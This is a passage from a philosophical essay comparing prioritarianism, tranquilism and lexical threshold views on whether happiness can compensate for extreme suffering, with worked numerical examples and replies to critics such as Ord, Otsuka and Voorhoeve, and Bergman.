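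Adler and Treich prefer power functions for a different reason. If we double all the welfare numbers, a power function ranks outcomes as before, but an exponential function behaves as if *a* had doubled. They find it hard to see what fact about people's lives could justify this change. An exponential prioritarian can reply that *a* has meaning only relative to a unit. In the four cases the unit is one headache, and someone who switched to half-headaches would have to halve *a*. This dependence on a unit seems a smaller problem than being unable to handle bad lives at all, but it means that nobody can choose a sensible value for *a* without first deciding how large the unit is.

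### How fast the weight grows

With a = 1, lowering one person from 0 to −5 reduces V by exp(5) − 1, or about 147.4. Raising someone from 0 adds less than 1 to V however high they rise, because g never reaches 1. Making up for this loss therefore requires raising at least 148 people from 0.

| One person falls from 0 to | Cost | People who must gain, at the least |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| −5 | 147.4 | 148 |
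| −10 | about 22,025 | 22,026 |
| −20 | about 485 million | about 485 million |

A value of a = 1 is very steep, but even with a = 0.1, the victim's loss in Case B is exp(999) − exp(−1), or about 10 to the power 434. The million winners together gain about 35,000. The rule still has a compensation rate, because some number of winners would outweigh the loss, but that number has more than 430 digits.

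In practice such a rule works almost like a threshold. Suppose that ten billion people are at 10, and that all but one of them could become happier without limit. With a = 0.1, their gains can add at most about 3.7 billion to V. If the remaining person falls below about −220, his loss exceeds this, and no gain to the others can make up for it. A population a thousand times larger would lower this point only to about −289. Unlike a true threshold, the point depends on the size of the population, and the weight changes smoothly as welfare falls past it.

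This result may appeal to someone who thinks that no ordinary pleasure could justify torture, but the same arithmetic makes the number of victims almost irrelevant. With a = 0.1, a person who is 138 units worse off than another gets about a million times the weight. Suppose one person is at −9,990 and 999,999 people are at 10 in one world, while all million are at −9,800 in a second. The rule ranks the second world higher, although a million people there suffer nearly as badly as the single victim in the first, and few people who put suffering first would accept that ranking.

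A smaller a removes this problem but creates another. Case B is a tie when a is about 0.00065. Near that value, the victim's agony and the winners' combined gains roughly balance, but the rule gives a person at 0 less than 1% more weight than a person at 10, so in everyday choices it would be hard to distinguish from the plain sum. As with a constant k, one setting has to handle both the difference between a dull life and a pleasant one and the difference between a pleasant life and torture.

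Prioritarians don't have to use an exponential function. They could choose a g whose slope levels off below some welfare level, say at 50 times its slope at welfare 10. The victim's loss in Case B would then count for at most 500,000, against a gain of nearly a million, so the rule would accept the trade. With a limit well above 100, the rule could reject this trade, but a few million more winners might reverse that result, just as they would under weak negative utilitarianism.

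### The limit: the worst-off person first

As a grows, the exponential rule approaches leximin, short for "lexical maximin". Leximin ranks two outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is in each. If there is a tie, it compares the second-worst-off people, and so on up. Power functions also approach leximin as γ grows.

Suppose one person falls from 5 to 4 while others rise from 6 without limit. With a = 0.1, a single winner can make up for the fall. It takes 5 winners with a = 1, about 22,000 with a = 5, and about 485 million with a = 10. Some number of winners is enough for any finite a, but no number is enough under leximin.

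Nobody in this example is badly off, which shows how little leximin has to do with suffering. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* gives a case closer to a real choice. Darsh and a group of other people have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets occasional tension headaches. A pill could either cure everyone in the group or stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse. Under leximin, the pill goes to Darsh, even if the group has thousands of members. Someone who puts the worst suffering first would presumably want to cure the thousands.

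### When the number of people changes

Ranking outcomes with different numbers of people requires deciding what an additional life is worth. The 1 in 1 − exp(−aw) doesn't affect the ranking when the population is fixed, but without it every additional life would lower V, however happy it was. Including the 1 means that a life at exactly 0 adds nothing. If a = 0.1, adding a life at +5 raises V by 0.39 and adding one at −5 lowers it by 0.65, so preventing a miserable life matters more than creating an equally happy one.

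The gentle slope at high levels of welfare has a less attractive consequence. Ten billion people at welfare 100 score slightly less than 10 billion, the same as about 105 billion people at welfare 1. A slightly larger population at welfare 1 therefore ranks higher, although its total welfare is almost nine-tenths lower. The plain sum also ranks a huge population of barely good lives above a smaller population of excellent ones, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, but only when the total is higher. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* (Francis 2022) examines the charge that this extra implication is a reason to reject prioritarianism.

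Below zero, the curve gives extra weight to intense suffering. Under the plain sum, a trillion lives at −1 are as bad as ten billion at −100. With a = 0.1, it takes about two thousand trillion lives at −1 to be as bad. A reader who gives priority to intense suffering will probably prefer the larger figure, but the rule still ranks enough slightly bad lives as worse than any given number of terrible ones. Parfit denied that the priority view applies when different people would exist in different outcomes, and said that such cases need other principles.

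### Before and after the dice fall

Suppose that in Case B nobody knows who the victim will be. A million and one people each have about a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 and otherwise gain 1. Everyone's expected welfare rises by about 0.99.

Ex ante prioritarianism applies g to each person's expected welfare and adds up the results. It accepts the gamble because each person's prospects improve. Ex post prioritarianism adds up g(w) across people in each possible outcome, then takes the expectation of those sums. With a = 0.1, it rejects the gamble because somebody is certain to end up at −9,990.

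The ex ante prioritarian accepts a gamble that she knows will end in an outcome she considers worse than the result of refusing, whoever turns out to be the victim. The ex post prioritarian refuses a gamble that is in everyone's interest, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* shows that, if a gamble is good for a person to the extent that it raises her expected welfare, no extension of prioritarianism to risk avoids both problems. Any rule that favours transfers to the worse off has one problem or the other. The plain sum avoids both, but only because the distribution of welfare makes no difference to it.

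Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, turned this into an influential objection to the ex post version. In a version of their case, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, each equally likely, and must choose a treatment before she knows which.

| Treatment | If the impairment is severe | If it is slight | Expected welfare | Ex post score (square root) |
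|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

Anandi's expected well-being is highest with the treatment for the slight impairment, but ex post prioritarianism favours the other treatment. Nobody else is involved, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve ask why morality should overrule a choice that is reasonable from her own point of view.

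Otsuka and Voorhoeve then replace the two possible futures with two people. Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, with the same numbers as before. They think it makes sense to give Bernard priority in this case, because he is worse off and his claim competes with Chimwala's. Ex post prioritarianism treats the two cases alike, so in their view it ignores the difference between one person who might be badly off and a person who will be worse off than someone else.

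In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) replied with a hybrid principle that combines the ex ante and ex post versions. Such a compromise can give Anandi the treatment she would choose. Averaging the two scores, for example, gives 2.334 for the severe-impairment treatment and 2.369 for the other. But a hybrid also needs a weight for each part, and if the ex post part has enough weight, the result again goes against Anandi's choice.

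Other prioritarians restrict the view to conflicts between people, which leaves Anandi free to maximise her expected welfare. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) grants that the view may disregard the unity of a single life, but argues that this hardly counts against it as a view about justice between people. Others accept the verdict and say that a benefit to a child is morally more urgent if the child's life turns out badly than if it turns out well, even when only one child is involved.

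Another reply is that a chance of losing 3 units may be worse for Anandi than an equal chance of gaining 3 is good. If her interests depend on the expected value of g(w) rather than of w, the treatment for the severe impairment is better for her, and the conflict disappears. But this works only if the right degree of caution within a life matches the right degree of priority between lives, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless one explains the other.

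### Ord's counterexample

*A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* (Ord 2015) presents a harder case for the ex post version. Two people face a coin toss that leaves both at welfare 4 if it lands heads and both at 100 if it lands tails. The alternative is to put one at 36 and the other at 49 for certain. The gamble gives each person an expected welfare of 52, more than either gets from the safe option, and leaves them equal whatever happens. Yet with the square root as g, ex post prioritarianism picks the safe option, which scores 6 + 7 = 13, over the gamble, which scores ½(2 + 2) + ½(10 + 10) = 12.

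Anandi's case showed that prioritarianism can go against someone's expected welfare. Ord adds that it can go against everyone's expected welfare while also making things less equal. He thinks this should trouble the many people who became prioritarians because they prefer more equal distributions.

His numbers depend on where the zero is. If everyone's welfare is 100 units higher, with the square root as before, the gamble scores about 24.3 and the safe option about 23.9, so the gamble ranks higher. But the objection still holds, because Ord explains how to find similar numbers for any strictly concave g. With the exponential form and a = 0.1, a gamble that leaves both people at −10 or both at +20 scores −0.85, while a certain 3 for one and 4 for the other scores 0.59. Moving the zero can't change this ranking. The problem comes from the curve, which penalises risk as well as inequality.

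Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug replied in 2019 that prioritarians place no intrinsic weight on inequality, so Ord's case shouldn't bother them more than any other case in which the view goes against everyone's expected welfare. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, argues that this reply dismisses the problem too easily, because a utilitarian could likewise dismiss every complaint about unfair distributions by pointing out that utilitarians place no weight on distribution.

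Alexandrie instead defends ranking options by the expected value of what economists call the equally distributed equivalent, the level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual outcome if everyone had it. In Ord's case, the gamble's equivalents are 4 and 100, which average 52. For the safe option, the average of the square roots is 6.5, so the equivalent is 6.5² = 42.25, and the rule ranks the gamble higher. The rule ranks certain outcomes exactly as ordinary prioritarianism does. It penalises inequality but is neutral about a risk that everyone shares, and Alexandrie proves that it avoids every case of Ord's type.

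Whether Alexandrie's rule still counts as prioritarian is open to dispute. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether two people both get 0 or both get 1. In a second, it decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 in both lotteries. McCarthy's *The Priority View* defines prioritarianism so that it must be indifferent between them, because the view is supposed to ignore how people compare with each other. With the square root, Alexandrie's rule gives the first lottery a score of 0.5 and the second 0.25. Alexandrie responds that Parfit's lecture didn't discuss risk, and that a prioritarian may have another reason to prefer the first lottery, namely the chance that nobody ends up at 0.

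A more practical problem is that the rule loses separability under risk. If Anandi is the only person in the world, the rule ranks her treatments by her expected welfare and chooses the one for the slight impairment. If there is also one other person, whom the treatment doesn't affect and whose welfare is certain to be 100, the scores become about 37.99 for the severe-impairment treatment and 37.94 for the other, so the rule chooses the severe-impairment treatment. If the other person's welfare is 50, it chooses the slight-impairment treatment again. To choose a treatment by this rule, her doctor would need to know how well off unaffected people are, perhaps even the ancient Egyptians.

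## What follows if happiness is only the absence of craving?

Unlike weak negative utilitarianism and prioritarianism, tranquilism does not treat happiness as good in itself. Hedonists measure wellbeing by pleasure and pain, on a scale that runs from bad through neutral to good. In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) replaces this with a scale that has moments free of craving at the top and ranks other moments lower the stronger the craving in them.

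A craving, in Gloor's sense, is a felt need for the present experience to be different. It can be a need for something imagined, such as a cold drink on a hot day, or a need to be rid of something present, such as a tight shoe or a pain so bad that the sufferer wants the whole experience to end no matter what. Cravings differ from goals because a craving exists only while someone feels it, whereas a student who wants a degree still has that goal while she is asleep. Gloor imagines longing for a day at the beach while at work, and then forgetting about it during an enjoyable conversation with a colleague. Once he has forgotten, nothing is wrong any more, even though he never gets to the beach.

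Pleasure therefore helps only by removing cravings or keeping them away. Intense pleasure does this by filling a person's attention, so that they stop noticing hunger, worry and boredom. Meditation or absorbing work can do the same with much less pleasure, and Gloor counts all these states without craving as equally perfect.

Tranquilism covers only the value of experiences, moment by moment. He offers it as one part of a moral view that may also give weight to people's goals and to cooperation between people who want different things.

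### A sum without happiness

Gloor ranks experiences but gives no formula for adding them up. The simplest one is

V = −(the sum of c over all people and all moments)

where c is the strength of a person's craving at a moment, and is 0 when there is none. The highest possible score is 0. An outcome in which everyone is content reaches it, however much or little pleasure they feel. So does an empty world, if being unconscious counts as being free of craving, and this leads to an objection discussed later.

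The formula has no term for happiness, so it needs no compensation rate between happiness and suffering. There is also no need to match a pleasure to a pain of equal intensity. Multiplying every craving by a constant k, such as 3, doesn't change the ranking. The zero point is not arbitrary, because it is where craving stops.

Tranquilism specifies that cravings are what count, but not how to weigh them against each other. Suppose agony has strength 100 and mild thirst has strength 1. If badness is strength times duration, 100 hours of thirst are as bad as one hour of agony. If strength is first raised to the power 1.5, it takes 1,000 hours. If agony lies beyond a threshold, no amount of mild thirst is as bad. Gloor says only that stronger cravings are worse, so tranquilism can be combined with a plain sum, rising weights or a threshold.

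Tranquilism removes the compensation rate between pleasure and suffering, but a view that combines it with goods other than experience needs a rate for each of them. For example, a mountaineer might endure weeks of cold and exhaustion to reach a summit she has dreamed of for years. Her experiences would be worse than if she had stayed comfortably at home. If her achievement has value of its own, a complete moral view must include a rate for how much craving that achievement makes up for.

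### Case B, twice

Case B sets one person's torture against small gains for a million people. Under tranquilism, no one can start at a welfare level of 10, so the case needs restating. In the restated version, the torture adds one moment of craving at strength 10,000 to a person who had none.

In one version, the million winners are already content and the trade gives each of them some extra pleasure. Their cravings stay at 0, so V falls by 10,000 and the rule rejects the trade. It would do so even if there were a billion winners, or if the victim lost only 1 unit through a headache. The headache case is the source of the pinprick objection discussed later.

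In the other version, each winner has a craving of strength 1, and the trade removes it. V then rises by 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000, the same as under the plain sum of happiness and suffering, so the rule allows the torture.

| How the rule weighs cravings | Gains add pleasure to contented people | Gains relieve craving |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −10,000, rejects | +990,000, accepts |
| Strength to the power 1.5 | −1,000,000, rejects | 0, a tie |
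| Threshold that only the torture passes | Rejects | Rejects |

The tie in the table depends on how strong the winners' cravings were before the trade. If the trade reduced each craving from strength 4 to 3, each winner's relief would count for about 2.8, and the total would be about +1.8 million.

The version with relief is much closer to ordinary life. Gloor observes that something nearly always bothers us a little, such as thirst, an itch or a worry. If cravings are simply added up, the rule favours the trade once it relieves a craving for a little over 10,000 people, about 1% of the million. In the uranium mine example, electricity counts as a benefit when it warms a cold house, but not when it only sharpens the picture for someone already absorbed in a film. With enough cold houses, the rule favours the mine. Some people may turn to tranquilism because they think no pleasure could justify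 torture. It blocks trades for pleasure alone, but it still allows trades for small comforts unless they add a threshold.

### Epicurean and minimalist relatives

Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain is gone. Writers on his school distinguish kinetic pleasure, such as drinking when thirsty, from static pleasure, the condition of someone free from pain and distress. Knutsson (2019) compares several scholars' readings of this distinction, of which J. S. Purinton's is the closest to Gloor's view. In Purinton's reading, freedom from pain doesn't feel pleasant but is the best condition a mind can be in, so adding a bodily pleasure would feel good without improving that condition.

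Another scholar, John Cooper, suggests that static pleasure ranks so high because exciting pleasures often come mixed with frustration. But he allows that music, gardening and conversation usually don't. Knutsson replies that those pleasures are really forms of tranquillity. Even if Knutsson is right, this only explains why a troubled pleasure is worse than an untroubled one. A hedonist would still want to know why a strong untroubled pleasure is no better than a mild one.

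Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, groups tranquilism with other theories on which nothing is good for a person except as the absence of something bad. He contrasts them with theories that subtract the bad from the good, on the assumption that enough good always offsets the bad, at least within one life. On these theories, a life with any amount of unbearable agony can be better than a completely untroubled life if it also contains enough happiness. Ajantaival complains that defenders of this assumption rarely say what justifies it.

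Some minimalist views concern more than experience. Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism counts frustrated preferences as bad and gives no credit for creating new preferences and satisfying them. A preference can be frustrated without the person knowing, so his view can count an early death as bad for someone whose plans it cuts short. Tranquilism by itself can't count the death as bad for that person, because the dead crave nothing. The theory that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them also has minimalist versions. In these versions, ignorance or lack of freedom makes a life worse, while knowledge or freedom can at most bring it up to an untroubled level.

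Minimalists also disagree about how to weigh bad things against each other. In *Minimalist Axiologies*, Ajantaival (2024) gives priority to preventing unbearable suffering, but he discusses minimalist views on which enough mild suffering outweighs any agony.

### Does contentment lack anything?

Gloor's main argument looks at a contented moment from the point of view of the person in it. Someone is eating potatoes, absorbed in the meal and wanting nothing to be different. Pizza would have given her more pleasure, but nothing seems to her to be missing while she eats, and the comparison occurs only to a person considering both meals from outside.

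Many people will reply that bliss is still better than contentment. In a well-known example aimed at Epicurus, the philosopher Tim O'Keefe imagines a person who is warm, full and not thirsty. He is offered a small piece of dark chocolate and enjoys it very much. Surely he now feels more pleasure than before.

Knutsson (2022) disputes the description of the case. He defends the claim that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. An undisturbed experience, in his strict sense, contains none of the 52 unpleasant feelings listed in an encyclopedia entry on hedonism, from ache to vexation, and none of several dozen others he adds, including impatience and feeling unlucky. A warm, well-fed man can easily be a little bored, and the chocolate may relieve his boredom. Schopenhauer similarly explained pleasure as satisfying a lack or distracting us from one. The philosopher Thomas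 Metzinger, whom Gloor quotes, suspects that people often call their state "neutral" when they are mildly dissatisfied and have stopped noticing it.

This weakens the chocolate example, but it also makes Knutsson's claim hard to confirm, because if hardly anyone has had a completely undisturbed experience, few people can report that nothing feels better than one. He argues only that the question is still open, which seems fair.

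Gloor doesn't need Knutsson's claim, because he can agree that the chocolate brings more pleasure but deny that this makes the moment better. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and Gloor compares his own view with the common reply that the fool doesn't notice anything lacking. But a hedonist can give that reply and still reject tranquilism, because anyone who eats the chocolate can feel the pleasure it adds, while the fool cannot feel the absence of philosophy.

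The hedonist can also say that an improvement doesn't have to meet a need. A person who wanted nothing can still be glad of a present. Her lack of complaint beforehand shows that her situation wasn't bad, but not that it couldn't have been better. Gloor more or less grants this when he says that a hedonist could accept most of his description of experience and still value great happiness above mild happiness. They then disagree about whether one moment can be worse than another when nobody in it feels anything wrong, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

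In his essay *Tranquility Ethics*, Colin McGinn imagines someone filling your time with delightful diversions. You don't welcome them, because they crowd out other things you care about. On his view, you want pleasure to spare you the discontent of unsatisfied desires. The example is a good case against maximising pleasure but weaker support for tranquilism, since pleasure can have value and still crowd out too much else.

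Peak experiences, such as holding one's newborn child or winning a championship after a lifetime of training, look like the hardest cases for Gloor. He replies that much of their appeal comes from their meaning in a person's life. If the same feelings came from fake memories, he expects they would lose much of their attraction. He is probably right, and this shows that people value more than pleasure in these moments. But some people would still choose the fake triumph over an evening of potatoes. Under tranquilism, that choice can only reflect a goal or a craving of theirs, since neither experience is better.

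### Accepting pain for joy

People often put up with discomfort for the sake of pleasure. Gloor mentions diners who stay hungry all day to enjoy an expensive dinner more. Suppose the hunger adds 6 units of craving to the day of a diner who would otherwise have been content. If the dinner leaves him no freer of craving than an ordinary meal would have, going hungry lowers V by 6 units. Ord objected that weak negative utilitarianism rejects trades that everyone wants. His objection seems to apply with more force here, because no amount of extra enjoyment would make up for the hunger.

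One reply is that the diner's choice prevents craving. If he had eaten a sandwich at noon, he might have spent the evening wishing he had waited. This may be true of some diners, but we can suppose that this one would have forgotten about the restaurant.

The better reply uses Gloor's distinction between cravings and desires based on reflection. The diner may have decided that he wants a life with memorable meals in it. Gloor thinks people can adopt such a goal, or decline to, without making a mistake. A moral view that respects people's goals can then approve of the dinner even though the day's experiences were worse. This avoids the objection only because tranquilism is only part of the view. Someone who used V alone to rank outcomes would have to say that the diner's day went badly.

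### Is craving what moves people?

Gloor's other argument is about motivation. He imagines you lying in bed at three in the morning, comfortable and half asleep. You could have the most intense pleasure of your life, but you would have to walk through the cold for a minute to reach it. After two hours of pleasure you would go back to sleep and remember nothing in the morning. You might go because you have made pleasure one of your goals, or because you imagine it and begin to crave it. If neither is true, you will stay in bed, and Gloor finds nothing wrong with that.

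He concludes from cases like this that the discomfort of wanting drives us in the moment, rather than the desirability of future pleasure. This would explain why a person who craves a drink may be just as satisfied with a distraction or with falling asleep.

Early readers of Gloor's paper objected that people also act out of pleasant anticipation. A woman planning a holiday, for example, keeps working on the plans because she is excited. Gloor answers that she isn't craving anything, because she already feels good, and that the expectation of reaching her goals motivates her. He admits that people who often feel motivated in this way may find tranquilism less attractive.

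A related suggestion is that happiness is the opposite of craving, a felt wish for the present experience to continue. Gloor's counterexample is the contentment that a sleeping pill brings, since people rarely fight off sleep to prolong it. So some happiness involves no wish for the experience to continue, but a hedonist can accept this and say that other kinds involve such a wish.

A complete account of motivation would still leave open the question of what has value. Even if craving is the only thing that motivates us, pleasure might be good for people who have no urge to seek it, just as sleep is good for a child who doesn't want to go to bed. Gloor agrees that neuroscience alone cannot answer the question of value.

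A more recent argument, in Broi's *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure* (2026), starts from the common assumption that pleasure is fundamentally a physical or functional state. Broi argues that this state motivates us to seek, among other things, pleasure itself, so pleasure always comes with something like a desire for it. If nothing else about pleasure makes it valuable, its value depends on the attitude of the person who feels it, and so isn't intrinsic.

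Tranquilism also ties value to a person's attitude, but Broi's argument gives it little support. Broi means the argument to cover displeasure as well as pleasure, so it doesn't show that only suffering counts. Pleasure can also be valuable even if its value depends on being wanted, so on Broi's view, people's pleasures could count in favour of an outcome if they want those pleasures to continue. Someone who thinks pleasure is intrinsically valuable can also deny that the feeling of pleasure reduces to a physical or functional state, though Broi expects few ethicists to be happy with the consequences.

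### Pain without craving

Patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report that they feel pain but are not bothered by it. Gloor takes this as support for his view that pain isn't bad without a craving for it to end. If we would see no reason to treat such a pain for the patient's sake, then the craving seems to be what makes ordinary pain bad.

Ajantaival distinguishes tranquilism from views on which the unpleasantness of an experience is bad whatever the person's attitude to it. A defender of such a view can give the same answer as a tranquilist, by saying that the patients have lost the unpleasantness and kept only the sensation. Asymbolia would help decide between the theories only if a patient found the pain unpleasant and still had no wish for it to stop, and it isn't clear how a patient would describe this.

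Severe depression might seem to be the opposite case, a bad state without craving. Some patients are so apathetic that they make no effort to change anything. Gloor replies that these patients lack drive and hope but still have a need to feel better. That is plausible for many patients. But he adds that without this need we wouldn't call the feeling bad, which comes close to making his theory true by definition. If every bad experience counts as containing a craving because it is bad, no patient's report could count against the theory.

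### A report from a retreat

Some meditators claim to have experienced complete contentment. In *Notes on equanimity from the inside*, Stefan Torges (2026) describes a deep calm he felt halfway through his second ten-day retreat. His back still hurt, but that somehow felt all right. He found the calm clearly preferable to the bliss and joy he had felt earlier in the retreat, though not because it was more pleasant. He felt no urge to make it last and no loss when it ended.

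His report fits Gloor's claims that pain can occur without suffering and that contentment isn't a second-rate kind of pleasure. It fits less well with the claim that all craving-free states are equally good, since he preferred one of them to bliss. A tranquilist could say that the bliss contained some craving for more of itself, and he does describe it as demanding more.

*Notes on equanimity from the inside* describes one person's memory of an unusual state, and he himself doubts how much weight it deserves. A reader pointed out in reply that people who first meet a strange emotion under the influence of a teaching will struggle to judge it impartially. The same reader had been in moods in which his own death seemed acceptable, and asked why he should trust those moods over his usual strong wish to live.

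At one point in the retreat, Torges saw images of all his friends dying horribly, and they didn't distress him. Their deaths would still have been terrible. If someone in that state can find nothing wrong with such a scene, then the fact that they also find nothing wrong with the absence of joy is weak evidence that joy has no value.

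## How can a rule place some suffering beyond compensation?

Tranquilism blocks some trades between suffering and happiness by giving happiness no value of its own. A lexical threshold rule does give happiness value and lets it compensate for headaches, boredom and perhaps a broken arm, but not for the worst suffering.

The simplest version gives each outcome a pair of numbers, (E, R). E, for extreme suffering, is the total of all suffering beyond the threshold, written as a negative number. R, for the rest, is all happiness minus all milder suffering. The rule ranks these pairs lexically, so the outcome with the higher E is better, and R matters only when E is equal.

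Suppose an experience counts as extreme when it contains more than 5,000 units of suffering. If we write each pair as a change from the present, refusing the trade in Case B gives (0, 0), and accepting the torture for the million winners gives (−10,000, +1,000,000). Accepting lowers E, so the rule rejects the trade, and would reject it even with a trillion winners. If the threshold is 20,000 instead, the torture falls below it and counts toward R. Accepting then gives (0, +990,000), so the rule accepts the trade, as the plain sum does.

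R still matters when two outcomes contain the same torture, because the happier one is then better. The rule ranks outcomes rather than banning torture, so it allows trades within extreme suffering. Torturing one person to spare two others the same torture raises E. But easing someone's torture by a single unit also raises E, so it takes priority over any amount of happiness for anyone else.

E can include either the whole of each extreme experience or only the part above the threshold, with the remainder going into R. With the threshold at 5,000, this choice affects how one person suffering 10,000 units compares with two people suffering 7,000 each. Counting whole experiences gives E totals of −10,000 and −14,000, so the outcome with one victim is better. Counting only the part above the threshold gives −5,000 and −4,000, so the outcome with two victims is better. Both versions reject Case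 B. The examples below use whole experiences unless otherwise stated.

### One terrible experience, or a terrible total

The rule so far has an intensity threshold, which a single experience can cross whatever happens to other people. Suffering crosses a total threshold when its sum across everyone in an outcome is large enough. The essay *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* distinguishes these two versions and objects to both.

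Suppose the threshold is 5,000 units in each version, and the choice is between one person suffering 6,000 and a hundred people suffering 4,000 each.

| Threshold | One person at 6,000 | A hundred people at 4,000 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | (−6,000, 0) | (0, −400,000) | The hundred |
| Total | (−1,000, −5,000) | (−395,000, −5,000) | The one |

With an intensity threshold, none of the hundred suffers enough to affect E, and adding any number of people like them wouldn't affect it either. With a total threshold, E is the amount by which all suffering together exceeds 5,000, so the number of people suffering can affect it.

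A total threshold has the odd consequence that the rule loses separability, meaning its verdict on a trade can depend on unrelated suffering. Someone might happily put up with a poke from a paperclip in exchange for ice cream. If total suffering is below the threshold, the rule can permit this. If the total has already passed the threshold, the poke lowers E and no amount of ice cream can make up for it. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* points out that the verdict could then depend on whether somebody broke a leg ten thousand years ago, or three galaxies away.

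The world's total suffering presumably passed any modest threshold long ago. Once every available outcome lies beyond the threshold, the rule ranks outcomes by total suffering and uses happiness only to break ties, which is lexical negative utilitarianism. A defender could apply the threshold only to the suffering that a particular choice adds. But then two decisions that add 3,000 units each would both stay under the threshold of 5,000, while a single decision that did both things would exceed it. An intensity threshold avoids this problem, and it fits better with the idea that something about torture itself puts it beyond compensation.

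### Moments, lives and microseconds

An intensity threshold can apply to moments or to whole lives. A man might suffer 10,000 units under torture and then have enough happiness over the following decades to bring his lifetime welfare to +2,000. If the threshold applies to moments, the torture goes into E and his later happiness cannot make up for it. Nothing he suffered counts as extreme if the threshold applies to whole lives, because his life as a whole is good.

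A life can also cross a threshold on lives without any of its moments crossing a threshold on moments. Sixty years of steady misery at 100 units a year may contain no moment that anyone would call unbearable, but they add up to −6,000, which would cross a threshold of −5,000 on lives. So a threshold on lives suits someone who objects only to making up for one person's agony with other people's pleasure. Someone who thinks that nothing could make up for the agony, even for the victim, needs a threshold on moments.

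If a threshold applies to moments and intensity alone decides what counts as extreme, suffering can cross the threshold however briefly it lasts. Suppose the torture in Case B lasts an hour at a steady intensity. A microsecond of it contains about 0.000003 units of suffering. Under this rule, that microsecond still makes E negative, and avoiding it takes priority over the happiness of everyone who will ever live.

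Aaron Bergman, a utilitarian who defended a lexical threshold in 2025, first meant to accept this result but ended up unsure. He suspects that a nanosecond with a hand on a hot pan feels different from a nanosecond in the middle of an hour there. Vinding (2020) similarly suggests in *Clarifying lexical thresholds* that touching a very hot object for a split second may cause no suffering at all. Perhaps agony takes time to build up, so a microsecond of it never happens. That would make the problem less pressing in practice, but a complete rule should still specify how much a very brief agony would count.

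It can't be right to require that suffering last a minimum time, say a minute, to cross the threshold. If a torturer paused for a second after every 59 seconds, the suffering would never cross it.

Vinding discusses a better option, which is to call suffering unbearable when it is so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. On this view, a person may endure pain of constant intensity for a while and then find it unbearable. The threshold isn't fixed at a particular temperature or dose of pain. It depends on her overall state of mind, which a one-second pause would hardly restore. Someone kept at 50 degrees Celsius may at first merely be too hot, but after long enough she will be in a much worse state. The consent test explains why duration matters, but it doesn't specify how long the unbearable state has to last.

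### Does utilitarianism rule this out?

Many utilitarians assume that their theory already settles whether happiness can compensate for any suffering. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* describes utilitarianism as four claims: we ought to promote value, only wellbeing has value, wellbeing matters equally whoever has it, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it. According to the essay, the last claim implies that happiness can offset suffering.

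Bergman's own list adds a fifth claim, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total. He argues that these five claims don't imply that enough happiness offsets any suffering, because none of them specifies what kind of thing goes into the sum. That conclusion needs a further premise about how to represent welfare. It is enough to assume that all welfare lies on a single number line, that every bad has an equal and opposite good, and that enough small goods eventually exceed any large bad. People usually make these assumptions without noticing when they write −2 for a paper cut and 15 for a day at the beach.

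He proves the point with a rule much like the one above. Each life gets two numbers, the first counting its catastrophic experiences and the second recording everything else. Adding lives means adding the matching numbers, so (1, 40) and (0, 25) make (1, 65), regardless of the order of the lives or who lives which one. The outcome with fewer catastrophes is always better, and the second number breaks ties. The rule depends only on wellbeing, treats everyone alike, adds, and ranks the greatest total highest, yet it lets no amount of ordinary happiness offset one more catastrophe.

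The logic is sound if adding pairs counts as adding. A classical utilitarian could deny that it does. Sidgwick, who insisted on definite quantitative relations between pleasures and pains, might have said that the single scale was already part of the theory. Bergman's rule would then not count as utilitarian, but this wouldn't show that pleasure and agony fit on one scale. Bergman has shown that a utilitarian needs a separate argument for the single scale. He also needs a separate argument that some suffering is beyond compensation, because the algebra can show that his rule is coherent but not that it is true.

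### Giving up continuity

Like every lexical rule, the two-number rule lacks the Archimedean property. Critics sometimes reply that a famous theorem forbids this. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, we can give every outcome a single number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The conditions are:

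- Completeness: she prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third thing doesn't change which of them she prefers.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of C is small enough, and prefers B to the gamble when the chance of C is large enough.

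Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on whether rational people must satisfy these conditions, illustrates a failure of continuity with candy bars. Someone prefers two bars to one and prefers one bar to sudden death, but won't take any risk of sudden death for the second bar. (Most people do take such risks whenever they cross a road to a shop.)

The two-number rule violates continuity in the same way. To apply it to gambles, we can take the expected values of E and R separately and then compare the pairs. Let A be an outcome in which a million people gain 1 each, B the present, and C the torture with no gains. A one-in-a-million chance of C, with A otherwise, has an expected E of −0.01. B's is zero, so B is better. The same is true for any chance of C above zero. The theorem doesn't refute the rule, because it assumes continuity, which the rule violates.

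As Nakamura notes, Melvin Hausner was the first to extend the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory by dropping the continuity condition, in 1954. He showed that if preferences satisfy the remaining conditions, each gamble gets a list of expected values instead of a single one, and the person compares the lists lexically. These lists can be infinitely long.

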